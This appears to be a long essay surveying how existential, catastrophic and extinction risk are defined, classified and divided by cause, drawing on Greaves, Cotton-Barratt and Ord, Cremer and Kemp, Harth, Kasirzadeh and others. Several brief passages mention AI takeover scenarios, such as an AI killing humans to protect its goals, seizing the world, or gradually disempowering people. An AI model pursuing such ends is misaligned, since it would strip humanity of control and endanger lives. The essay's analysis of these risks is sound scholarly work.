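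This term weakens Zabel's argument that broad labels help teach newcomers the background concepts, because a biologist can learn how an ordinary outbreak differs from a catastrophic one without hearing anything about AI. But the term conveys that difference through the words "global catastrophic", which specialists had to add back to the name of their field.

In AI, Critch has spent years promoting "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" as replacements for "(long-term) AI risk" and "(long-term) AI safety", and suggests "large scale risk" for audiences who don't know what the "x" means. Someone replied that "AGI risk" and "AGI safety" would also be good terms but don't immediately convey the high stakes.

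Without such a qualifier, "AI risk" can refer to many different harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six kinds of catastrophic risk: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the use of AI in cyberattacks, sudden loss of human control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental risks, and geopolitical risks. Chin also uses mass unemployment, which is not one of the six, to illustrate how one harm can lead to another, since losing millions of jobs to automation could cause political instability and even the breakdown of society.

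Specialists do not agree on how to divide the subject. One overview in Chin's survey sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Another has separate categories for AI races and for failures inside organisations, and a third sorts the dangers by who is responsible. Chin finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Specialists also disagree about priorities. One work in the survey recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence a major research priority, while another recommends spending resources on the risks of more limited software instead.

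These dangers need different remedies. Against deliberate misuse, Chin lists identity checks on customers, efforts to detect malicious users and better protection of the models themselves. Checking customers does little against an AI system that acts on its own. For that danger, Chin suggests building systems that do not act as agents, or making it easier to see what agents are doing. Other disasters could develop from many small, interacting failures with no single culprit, and these call for an analysis of the whole system. Mass unemployment would need other experts, such as economists and welfare officials. "AI risk" therefore lacks much of what made separate labels attractive, because its dangers do not share one set of remedies or one responsible agency.

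A listener can also accept one AI danger and reject the others. King lists several meanings of p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years, the chance that it does so within 80–200 years, and the chance that we die soon after someone builds AGI. Two people who argue about the first chance may really disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI. If they argue about the last, they may disagree about whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or about how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the right goals.

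People who agree about the facts can also give very different numbers. A commenter in the same thread imagined Alice, who puts p(doom) at 90% because she expects AI to take power away from humans, and Bob, who puts it at 5% because he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Bob also thinks humans are 95% likely to lose power, but he accepts this as a tradeoff of building AI. Alice hears only the 5% and concludes that he expects humans to stay in charge. Asking separately about extinction and takeover would correct her misunderstanding, but replacing "doom" with "AI risk" would not.

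Even then, some dangers fit under two names. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, Chin would classify the danger as a misuse of AI, and 80,000 Hours could still cover it under its new focus. But the company that received the terrorist's order for synthetic DNA would call it a biosecurity problem.

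## Whether the outcomes called existential belong together

Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia all count as existential, but they have little in common on the surface. Whether they form one category depends first on the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the definitions in *The Monist* in 2024 and found difficulties with all of them.

### Four kinds of definition

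The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction. Greaves adds the word "premature", since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. She also thinks the definition should not be about *Homo sapiens* as such, because nothing terrible would have happened if humans slowly evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, or moved to other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

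Her main objection is that this version leaves out disasters that seem about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic could reduce humanity to a small subsistence population that never regains advanced technology. A totalitarian regime could use technology to keep permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Greaves therefore looks for a definition that covers any event about as bad as premature extinction or worse.

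One such definition depends on what actually happens afterwards. An event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Nobody can be sure of applying this definition correctly at the time. People who had just lost their freedom to a world dictatorship could not know whether they were living through an existential catastrophe, because the regime might be brief.

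Under this definition, even helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe. The help can slightly change who meets whom, and so which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this result a little strange but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and the definition gives no reason to stop helping strangers. She also considers counting only the harm within the event itself, but that would exclude extinction, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries after it.

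Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their motivating example is a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition, which requires the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, doesn't clearly cover this case. Excluding the regime seems wrong, since people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other existential catastrophe, but including it seems odd if humanity later escapes. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later, because it destroys most of the expected value. If the regime then removes the last chance of escape, that is a second existential catastrophe.

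An expected value depends on probabilities, so Greaves asks which probabilities count and what it means for an event to change them. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, and the public still hopes for a successful revolt. If people later learned the truth, their estimate of humanity's prospects would fall sharply, and the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe if we defined catastrophes by how news changes people's estimates. Greaves would rather say that the discovery was only evidence of a catastrophe, so she considers only what the discovery would cause. In possible worlds where people could still overthrow the regime, mistakenly concluding that they couldn't would leave the regime just as weak as before. The discovery therefore doesn't make permanent dictatorship any more likely, but the original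 takeover does.

Another solution is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had these in mind. President Kennedy seemed to mean something similar when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but one would have to decide which science should supply the chances, since physics, psychology and political science describe the same crisis at different levels. She leans towards probabilities based on the evidence.

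Most writers, including Bostrom and Ord, define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything reduces it. The best future is still possible under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse, and a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring back even an extinct humanity. If potential means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, the definition leaves out disasters that consist of people acting badly, such as a permanent dictatorship. The remaining meaning is expected value. Greaves concludes that a sensible definition in terms of potential is equivalent to one in terms of expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term.

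That conclusion is right for ranking risks, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of "potential". A gifted child still has potential even if everyone expects her to waste her talents. Someone who defines existential catastrophe by potential may want to keep this distinction between what humanity could do and what it will probably do. Greaves's examples show that it is hard to keep the distinction without excluding some of the worst outcomes.

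### When humanity recovers

The definitions can disagree about a single event. Suppose that a worldwide dictatorship cuts the chance of a flourishing future from 0.6 to 0.2, but the regime later falls and humanity flourishes after all. Suppose also that a flourishing future is worth 100 and every other future is worth nothing, meaning no better than immediate, painless extinction. The dictatorship lowers expected value from 60 to 20, a loss of two-thirds. Greaves says that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%, and this loss is large enough only under the 50% threshold.

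| Definition | Was the takeover an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No, because humanity survived |
| Loss of actual value | No, because the flourishing future arrived |
| Loss of at least 50% of expected value | Yes |
| Loss of at least 90% of expected value | No |
| Loss of potential, meaning the best possible future | No, because flourishing remained possible |
| Loss of potential, meaning expected value | Yes at 50%, no at 90% |
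| Permanent destruction of potential (Bostrom) | No in hindsight, though it may have looked permanent at the time |

Greaves complicates the answer by adding the word "permanent" to her preferred definition. She wants to exclude a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would be over by 2200. The dictatorship in the example also ended, so in hindsight it did no permanent damage either. At the time of the takeover, however, the expected loss covered the whole future. Greaves seems to judge permanence from that earlier point, because she is willing to describe an unlikely escape from a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe followed by its opposite.

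Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this opposite an "existential eucatastrophe", from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. It is an event that leaves much more expected value than before. The fall of the regime would qualify if it raised the chance of flourishing from 0.2 back to 0.6, because expected value would triple. The origin of life may have been another example. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", and think people should seek it as well as reduce existential risk.

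Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope often coincide. Greaves points out that making a very good outcome more likely does both when that outcome is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. The two aims diverge at the extremes. If the chance of flourishing were already 0.98, there would be much more to fear than to hope for, because making it certain would add only 2 points to expected value, while ruling it out would remove 98.

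The verdicts in the table also depend on the assumption that every other future is worthless. If a future that falls short of flourishing is still worth 50, then with the same probabilities the takeover lowers expected value only from 80 to 60. That loss of a quarter isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Classifying the event therefore requires an ethical judgment about how good a second-best future would be.

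### Extinction and stagnation

Bostrom's definition of existential risk can cover both extinction and a future in which humanity's development levels off too early, though far fewer moral theories count the second as a disaster. Critics object that grouping the two ties the widely shared fear of extinction to a contested ethical view, and that people who reject the view may then dismiss the fear as well.

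Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the most detailed version of this charge in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field has been dominated since Bostrom's early papers by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism with the transhumanism that inspired the field's first wave. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted both extinction and the failure to reach "technological maturity" as existential catastrophes. Technological maturity is a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Cremer and Kemp point out that humanity would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would put this outcome in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

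The figures they quote show how much depends on ethics. They give the low figure mentioned earlier, 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth. By one of Bostrom's estimates, a civilisation that spread through space could run 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives. Even if this larger future had only a one in a million chance of happening, it would account for nearly all of the expected value for someone who simply adds up happy lives. To that person, an event that confined humanity to a happy life on Earth would destroy almost all of that value. Someone who sees no loss in simulated people never existing would say the same event did little or no harm. These two people can agree on the facts and use the same definition, yet disagree about whether the event was an existential catastrophe.

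However, outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. A commenter in a discussion titled *Is existential risk a useless category?* objected to the claim that longtermist utilitarians must see only a "negligible" difference between two outcomes that both fall far short of utopia. The difference can be tiny compared with the distance to utopia but enormous in absolute terms. In the example above, 10<sup>16</sup> lives separate the happy Earth from extinction. This answers the accusation of callousness but doesn't justify using one word for both outcomes.

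Cremer and Kemp also argue that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. The surveys are evidence that the premises are unusual among philosophers and that transhumanists are an unusual group. But they don't establish how many people would share the conclusions, since someone can reject utilitarianism and still dread a permanent world dictatorship.

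### Potential without a theory of value

Defenders of the category can answer the charge of techno-utopianism. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about and want in the world, so their definition doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian or to want simulated minds. Greaves likewise lets readers replace expected value with the measure their own decision theory recommends. Ord deliberately leaves the content of humanity's potential open. He wants humanity to reach safety before working out what it wants to become, in what he calls the Long Reflection.

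Cremer and Kemp don't think an open definition works. They argue that humanity can't know it has reached safety unless it already knows which futures it must protect. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp ask why it would be one for people who mainly value freedom, equality or virtue. Similarly, a transhumanist would see slower technological progress as a danger, while many others would see it as a safety measure. They also consider an open definition less honest than Bostrom's in one respect. Readers can see and reject the values he wrote into his definition, but a vague word like "potential" may hide the values of whoever applies it.

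The defenders are right that the shorter definitions don't contain a techno-utopian theory. But when people fill in a definition with their own values, they may be talking about different events. P(doom) has the same problem, since a single number can stand for quite different disasters. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral views would condemn, which is a sensible way to reduce the problem. Nearly everyone would include a regime that keeps most people in misery, but only some people would include a civilisation that is content to stay on Earth.

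The defenders' second reply is that these outcomes share a real feature, permanence. Greaves notes that the standard examples all lower expected welfare across the whole of humanity's possible future. Societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it and then improving their defences. They can't do that if everyone is dead, the survivors can't rebuild or a regime has made resistance impossible, so the defences have to be in place beforehand.

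Permanence is hard to establish, though. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo argues that "unrecoverable" can only mean that recovery is unlikely, and that there is no obvious threshold for how unlikely it must be. Some people think the world is already unlikely to achieve long-term success. Ord expects dystopias to end eventually, but thinks extinction or collapse would then be more likely than a good future. Arepo concludes that most of the loss from such a dystopia would come from dying out earlier than necessary, so researchers could count it as a cause of premature extinction.

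This is a good argument about a dystopia confined to Earth, but it doesn't apply to a regime that spreads through the galaxy and lasts as long as the stars. Arepo accepts this, but would treat such a case as a question about how good life will be, separate from how long it will last. MacAskill similarly complains that "existential risk" blurs two quite different ways of affecting the future.

### Does the future split in two?

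Even if everyone agreed on what is valuable, "existential" would be a useful category only if there were a gap in value between the outcomes inside it and those outside. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their value varies continuously. The paper argues that their value probably does vary continuously.

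Bostrom's best reason for expecting a gap is that decent civilisations might gradually improve until they were close to ideal, so that any future above some threshold would end up near the top. Another possible reason is that value has a ceiling. A hundred billion happy people on an unspoiled Earth might be nearly as good as any future could be, so most surviving civilisations would come close to the maximum. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Rival groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others wasting it or filling it with suffering. The future could then fall almost anywhere between very bad and very good.

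*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the danger of looking only at existential risk with a choice about world government. In the example, terrorists have a 1% chance of using advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100 points, the government adds 1 point by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, a net loss of 4. Someone who cares only about avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as one. The paper recommends working on "grand challenges" instead, which it defines as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

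A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post presenting the same argument, defended the older category. The commenter suspected that most events with predictable effects on the very long term would leave humanity with less than 10% of what it could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, little of importance would fall outside the category. But this defence includes cases that people with different values will classify differently, such as a settlement that divides the galaxy among several powers, which one observer might see as a tragedy and another as a fair compromise.

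### Would "extinction risk" be better?

Many people use the words much more loosely than any of these definitions allow. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on AI often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things. Their examples come from both sides of the debate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to treat the terms as synonyms in an article on catastrophic risk, and Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues did not measure how common the problem is, but the examples are prominent enough to suggest that many readers have met it. Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and Cremer and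 Kemp report that journalists have repeatedly mistaken this for the chance of human extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues know that philosophers include collapse and dystopia in existential risk, but they propose understanding the term primarily as the risk of human extinction, since most of the public debate about AI concerns extinction. This would match ordinary usage but give an established technical term a second meaning, so a reader who went from their paper to Ord's book would find the same words used for a wider set of outcomes. "Extinction risk" already expresses the narrower idea, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended it in 2015 for any discussion where it is sufficient, because everyone understands it.

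Cremer and Kemp want a more thorough separation. They would have researchers study the probability of global catastrophes and of extinction scientifically, separately from the philosophical questions of how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are good or bad. A scientist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without deciding whether humanity should colonise space. This is the most useful proposal for risk assessment, because two teams with different values could check each other's work. Someone would still have to combine the science with a judgement about values before deciding how much to spend.

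"Extinction risk" is not entirely free of value judgements or ambiguity either. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because they think humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. A narrower term at least lets philosophers agree on the probability of extinction while disagreeing about its value.

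The harder question is what has to die out for an outcome to count as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that an AI system could kill every human and go on to build a civilisation of its own. That would be extinction in the ordinary sense, but human-originating civilisation would have survived. By Greaves's improved definition, Earth-originating, intelligent life would have survived too, provided it was sentient. Humanity could also lose its future without going extinct, if an AI that had taken over the world kept a few humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. For most listeners, "extinction risk" should mean the risk that no humans survive, and specialists who mean something else should say so.

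The main drawback of the term "extinction risk" is that it leaves out disasters with survivors, and it can also lead people to blame the wrong cause. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano destroys agriculture and everyone starves. Someone who looked only at extinction would record a volcanic disaster, though most of the damage was done when the regime took power. An estimate of extinction risk could reflect some of this damage if it covered thousands of years, because the regime made eventual extinction more likely. But the forecasts available to officials rarely extend beyond 2100.

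These omissions matter more than they used to. According to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, people who care most about the distant future have shifted over the last few years towards dangers they don't expect to kill everyone, such as an extreme concentration of power. "Extinction risk" would not describe that work. The post's author finds the shift confusing and suspects that some of it has social causes, so the shift is weak evidence that these dangers have become more serious. But it does show that some of the people who might adopt the narrower term would need another name for a growing part of their work.

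Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the broad term "existential catastrophe" but divide it into three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but can no longer influence the direction of their civilisation. Each needs its own evidence. Because humans are so widely dispersed, an argument for extinction must explain why nobody survives. An argument for irreversible collapse must explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just why they would fail to recover by a particular date.

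Separate estimates also give information that a single figure leaves out. Suppose some process has a 10% chance of leading to each of the three endpoints. The total existential risk is 10% if the three always occur together and 30% if no two ever do. Anyone who hears only the total can't tell how much of it is extinction, the part on which people with different values are most likely to agree.

A fund that works only to prevent pandemics that could kill everyone can therefore call its subject extinction risk without leaving anything out. If it also worked to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship, it would do better to name that as a second aim than to expect donors to infer it from the word "existential".

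## Whether the risk can be divided by cause

Even people who use one word for all existential catastrophes usually divide the risk by cause. They speak of "existential risk from AI" or "existential risk from nuclear war" as if each cause had its own share of the total. In *Existential Risk is a single category*, a forum post from 2020, Rafael Harth accepts such phrases as an approximation but argues that risk doesn't work this way. Existential risk is the probability of a set of outcomes, and those outcomes are defined without reference to their causes. Two or more causes can therefore contribute equally to the same catastrophe. His example is a nuclear war that partly destroys civilisation, after which an extremist group ends the world with an engineered virus. One forecaster might count this as a risk from nuclear weapons and another as a risk from bioterrorism, and the definition gives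 no reason to prefer either classification.

### Shares that add up to too much

Suppose that nuclear war alone has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, an engineered virus alone has the same chance, and a scenario like Harth's, which needs both, has a 2% chance. If only one of these three catastrophes can happen, the total risk is 4%. Preventing nuclear war would remove 3 percentage points, because it would stop both the catastrophe caused by war alone and the one that needs both causes. Preventing engineered viruses would also remove 3 points. Someone who treated these figures as shares of the total would count 6 points of risk instead of 4, because the combined scenario would be counted twice.

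There are several ways to assign the joint scenario.

| Rule | Nuclear war | Engineered virus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything that preventing the cause would stop | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Count only what the cause does alone | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Assign the joint scenario to the earlier event | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Assign the joint scenario to the final blow | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Split the joint scenario evenly | 2% | 2% | 4% |

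The even split has a mathematical justification. Eliminating nuclear war first would remove 3 points, and eliminating engineered viruses next would remove only 1. In the opposite order, the figures would be reversed. The average over both orders is 2 points for each cause. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and it adds up to the right total for any number of causes. The split is still a convention, because studying the war and the virus could not show that each was responsible for exactly half of the catastrophe. A historian might reasonably blame the war because it came first, while a doctor might blame the virus because it killed people.

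A donor deciding what to fund doesn't need to settle this. If nobody is working on engineered viruses, preventing nuclear war removes 3 points of risk, whatever share of the risk is attributed to it. If someone has already eliminated the viruses, preventing nuclear war removes only 1 point. A nuclear fund and a biosecurity fund could therefore each truthfully claim that success would remove 3 points, but a donor who gave to both and added their claims together would expect to remove more risk than exists.

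Harth shows that dividing the risk by cause can go wrong, but the size of the error depends on how much of the risk comes from joint scenarios. If the joint scenario had a 0.1% chance instead of 2%, the total would be 2.1% and the two figures would add up to 2.2%, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion meant that planes could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes. Most people would call the collision an accident, although it would not have happened without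 the attack. The example shows that such combinations occur on a small scale, but it is little evidence of how often they would occur among disasters that threaten everyone.

### One pandemic sorted in three ways

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify existential risks that don't rely mainly on their causes. An engineered pandemic is a useful test case for these classifications because it already has an obvious cause-specific label, biosecurity.

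*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and which human failures allow this to happen. It defines a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These include physical systems, human cells and organs, ecosystems, and technologies such as the food supply. A failure can spread through global natural processes, human networks, or things that copy themselves.

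In this scheme, a pandemic virus attacks the human body, copies itself and travels through airports. Avin and colleagues illustrate the human failures with a virus that escapes from a laboratory. A researcher may lack skill or misjudge the danger, the laboratory may have too few staff or reward the wrong behaviour, and outside bodies may fail to monitor it or enforce the rules. They contrast this with a pandemic that begins because a government spent too little on watching for disease in animals. The two outbreaks might look the same to a doctor, but they call for different policies. A pandemic could also start with an engineered virus, since someone could learn online how to make a pathogen at home.

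The scheme is mainly meant to find weaknesses that several dangers share, such as the dependence of food production on sunlight. It can also help an official decide which experts to call, and it may lead researchers to combinations of failures that nobody has studied. Even so, Avin and colleagues start with eight scenarios that have familiar names, including nuclear war and ecosystem collapse. They use the scheme to compare causes, so they still need names for those causes.

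Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, is dangerous only if the earthquake zone contains buildings or institutions that could fail. The formula is a way of thinking more than a calculation, because there is no agreed unit for vulnerability, but it implies that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

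In an engineered pandemic, the hazard is the virus. The vulnerabilities include busy travel networks, physical greetings, and distrust of the authorities who would organise a response. Liu and colleagues list synthetic biology as a form of exposure that society creates while pursuing other aims, and biological weapons as one that states maintain deliberately, for instance as a deterrent. A biosecurity programme could work on all of these, but it would need specialists in public trust and arms control as well as virologists.

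Liu and colleagues also argue that a catastrophe doesn't need a spectacular hazard. In what they call a "boring apocalypse", a minor shock could start a chain of failures in a fragile society, much as historical civilisations sometimes collapsed after small disturbances. They worry that governments will seize on simple remedies, such as faster vaccine production, and wrongly feel safe. They accept that some hazards would be too large for social resilience to matter, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable.

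One of their examples shows how a remedy for one cause can increase the risk from another. Surveillance with advanced AI might help catch someone engineering a pandemic. But it might also help a totalitarian regime find and repress its opponents, and it might reveal where a country had hidden nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An organisation that measured only biological risk would record a success, while someone with a broader remit would have to weigh that success against the dangers of tyranny and nuclear war.

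This classification is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe synthetic biology as a hazard in one place and as a form of exposure in another. They list AI as a form of exposure and misaligned AI as a vulnerability that people maintain on purpose. Each placement may make sense in context, but two analysts using the scheme could easily disagree about where a technology belongs, just as two forecasters could disagree about whether Harth's scenario is nuclear or biological.

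Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort dangers by how people could stop them. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. One of their examples is an engineered pandemic released by terrorists. It would grow in many steps as people infected one another, and it could reach everyone because people would carry it with them. Governments could try to prevent it by combating extremism and limiting access to dangerous information. If prevention failed, they would need to detect the outbreak early and act quickly. If the response failed too, isolated, self-sufficient refuges might protect some people. However, one researcher they cite thinks extra refuges would add little to the protection that submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide.

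Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given danger as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that it then leads to extinction. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three numbers halves that chance, but reducing c by five percentage points removes a quarter of the risk, while reducing e by five points removes all of it. They therefore advise funders to ask how many times they could halve each number, and they expect a large budget to do best when it supports defences that lower all three.

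This formula doesn't divide the risk into shares either. A perfect defence at any one of the three stages would remove the whole 0.1%, so crediting each stage with everything it could prevent would give 0.3%, the same overcounting as in Harth's example. Readers are unlikely to add three numbers they see multiplied together, but a list of risks by cause looks as if it should have a total.

| Classification | How it describes an engineered pandemic | Where people could act |
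|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | The virus attacks the human body, copies itself and travels through transport networks after people or institutions fail | Laboratory staffing and inspection; limits on human contact |
| Liu and colleagues | The virus is the hazard, physical contact and distrust are vulnerabilities, and synthetic biology and weapons programmes create exposure | Public trust, institutions and weapons policy, as well as vaccines |
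| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Terrorists release it, it grows by infection, and people carry it everywhere | Counter-extremism, early detection and refuges |

### What this means for cause labels

Cause labels fit some kinds of work better than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify five example disasters: a terrorist pandemic, an asteroid, a nuclear war started by a false alarm, a nuclear war that grows out of a conventional one, and an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. The five have different kinds of origin, but three become global in the same way, through a system that lets one step do enormous damage. Two of them end in the same way, with an environment that can't support people. The examples aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that specialists in a single cause are most useful for prevention, and that work on response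 and especially resilience is more likely to serve several causes at once.

Even for prevention, a familiar label can be too broad. If an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory despite safety precautions, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call it an accident, and recommend safer procedures or compulsory insurance instead of measures against extremism. "Biosecurity" covers both accidental and deliberate releases. Their list also includes two different nuclear wars. In the one started by a false alarm, a nuclear winter kills everyone. In the other, civilisation collapses and never recovers, and the survivors are later killed by a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. This second scenario is another version of Harth's problem, and calling it "nuclear risk" means blaming the war rather than the later disaster.

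Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose work that isn't tied to any cause. They compare humanity to a tightrope walker, who benefits more from a balancing pole than from trying to stop every gust of wind. The pole represents the ability of groups to combine information and make good decisions. They cite an experiment in which a prediction market, where people bet on future events, forecast rates of epidemic disease more accurately than an extrapolation from past trends. They also report that groups that do well at one task, such as negotiation, tend to do well at others, with a single factor explaining 43% of the variation in performance.

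That evidence comes largely from small groups doing set tasks, in conditions very different from those facing governments in a nuclear crisis. The proposal is also so general that a funder would find it hard to exclude anything, since better group decisions would improve schools and companies too. Yang and Sandberg also see an important role for cause-specific groups. They note that small, committed minorities have often identified new dangers, and cite people who now study asteroid impacts or work on AI safety, two groups that each formed around a single danger. A general ability to make good decisions is of little use unless someone has done the specialised work needed to understand the danger in question.

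### Catastrophes without a single decisive event

The joint scenarios so far have involved two large disasters, but a catastrophe might instead grow out of many smaller harms, which would make the risk much harder to divide by cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of disruptions, none of which would be existential alone, gradually weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions could include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation.

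Kasirzadeh presents the decisive view as the conventional one and quotes Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The accumulative view also includes a moment after which recovery is impossible, so the two views are closer than this contrast suggests. They differ over how much that moment explains. If a modest financial crisis destroyed a society that AI had been weakening for twenty years, an account that mentioned only the crisis would leave out most of what went wrong.

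Measuring each cause's share of the risk by how much its removal would prevent works badly here. Suppose that society collapses if at least seven of ten disruptions happen, and that all ten do. Preventing as many as three would still leave seven, so removing any one changes nothing and each disruption's share is zero, even though together they caused the collapse. An even split would give each of them a tenth. In the earlier example, the shares measured by removal added up to more than the total risk, while here they add up to zero. If ten organisations each worked to prevent a different disruption, they could all conclude that their own work was pointless, even though success by any four of them would have prevented the collapse.

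The accumulative hypothesis also blurs the distinction many people draw between existential risk and the social harms of AI. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said his worries about existential risk differed from the ethical concerns of another AI researcher, Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If enough social harms can add up to a collapse, some people working on bias or disinformation are also working on existential risk. The hypothesis could therefore bring together two groups that often compete for attention, but it would also make "AI risk" an even vaguer label.

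The hypothesis is weakest on permanence. Societies have recovered from propaganda, unemployment and corrupt governments many times, so anyone who calls the accumulation existential has to explain why this collapse would be different. Kasirzadeh answers that economic, political and social systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others, which then make the original failure worse. That could make a collapse deeper and faster, but it doesn't by itself show that people could never rebuild.

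Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue more modestly that AI systems much less capable than humans can already act as risk factors for catastrophes from other sources. For example, the belief that the United States and China are in an AI arms race could discourage cooperation, lead developers to neglect safety and increase the chance of war, whether or not either country gains a real advantage. They also discuss technology companies that have become hard for states to regulate, and the use of AI to watch citizens. This argument doesn't require the small harms to be irreversible, because the eventual catastrophe would come from a recognised danger such as nuclear war.

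Risk factors are easy to overlook when risks are listed by cause. Suppose an AI arms race raises the existential risk from nuclear war from 0.1% to 0.3%. A forecaster who sorted risks by cause would enter the whole 0.3% under nuclear war and leave the entry for AI unchanged. Yet an agreement to slow the arms race might remove two-thirds of that nuclear risk. An AI fund that looked only at the entry for AI would undervalue the agreement, and a nuclear fund might consider AI policy outside its remit.

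Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could make the world safer, and don't try to estimate its net effect. AI could, for example, speed up a response to a pandemic or help states verify a treaty. Their argument is therefore good evidence that the effects of AI extend beyond the usual label, but not that present AI increases existential risk overall.

### Judging the whole and its parts

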